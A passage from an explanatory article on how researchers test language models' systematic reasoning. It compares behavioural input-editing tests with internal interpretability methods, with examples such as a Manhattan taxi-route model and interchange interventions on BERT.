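Outsiders can't do any of this with closed models. They can only edit the input or, as Helff and colleagues did, check the output against an altered problem. Meng and colleagues removed words from documents to see which document Gemma relied on. This method needs only the input and the probability of the answer, but some providers don't return probabilities.

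### Whether behaviour is enough

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about a model by editing its input. The dispute goes back to the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They explained this by the structure of mental representations, in which "John", "loves" and "Mary" are reusable parts. Vegner and colleagues complain that many later studies presented as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn test only behaviour. In their view, even a task that no shortcut can solve doesn't settle whether a model has structured representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer from success that it does, but confirming this requires examining the model's internal workings. A model that fails may lack such representations, or have them and not use them.

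Li and colleagues make more modest claims, limited to behaviour. They call a model selective if its answer changes with the constraint, however it computes the answer. That property is what matters to someone who wants advice about a car wash. Behavioural tests can also expose a faulty representation. Vegner and colleagues cite a model trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan that predicted the next turn very well. When researchers forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes, because the street map it had learned contained roads that don't exist.

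Looking inside a model is most justified when we want to know what it will do with combinations that nobody has tested. A model that had stored a separate answer for each pairing it was trained on could respond correctly to every edit in the first table and still fail on a new pairing. Testing it on held-out combinations would reveal this, but only if the tester knows what was in the training data. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest that claims about the strongest kind of systematic behaviour may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

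Internal evidence is not conclusive either. Researchers still judge an interchange intervention by the model's output, and they can compare only a finite number of outputs with the rule. In MoNLI, they found complete agreement for groups of at most 98 examples, at one location in one model, BERT. This is evidence of a reusable part for those examples, but it does not show how BERT handled the rest.
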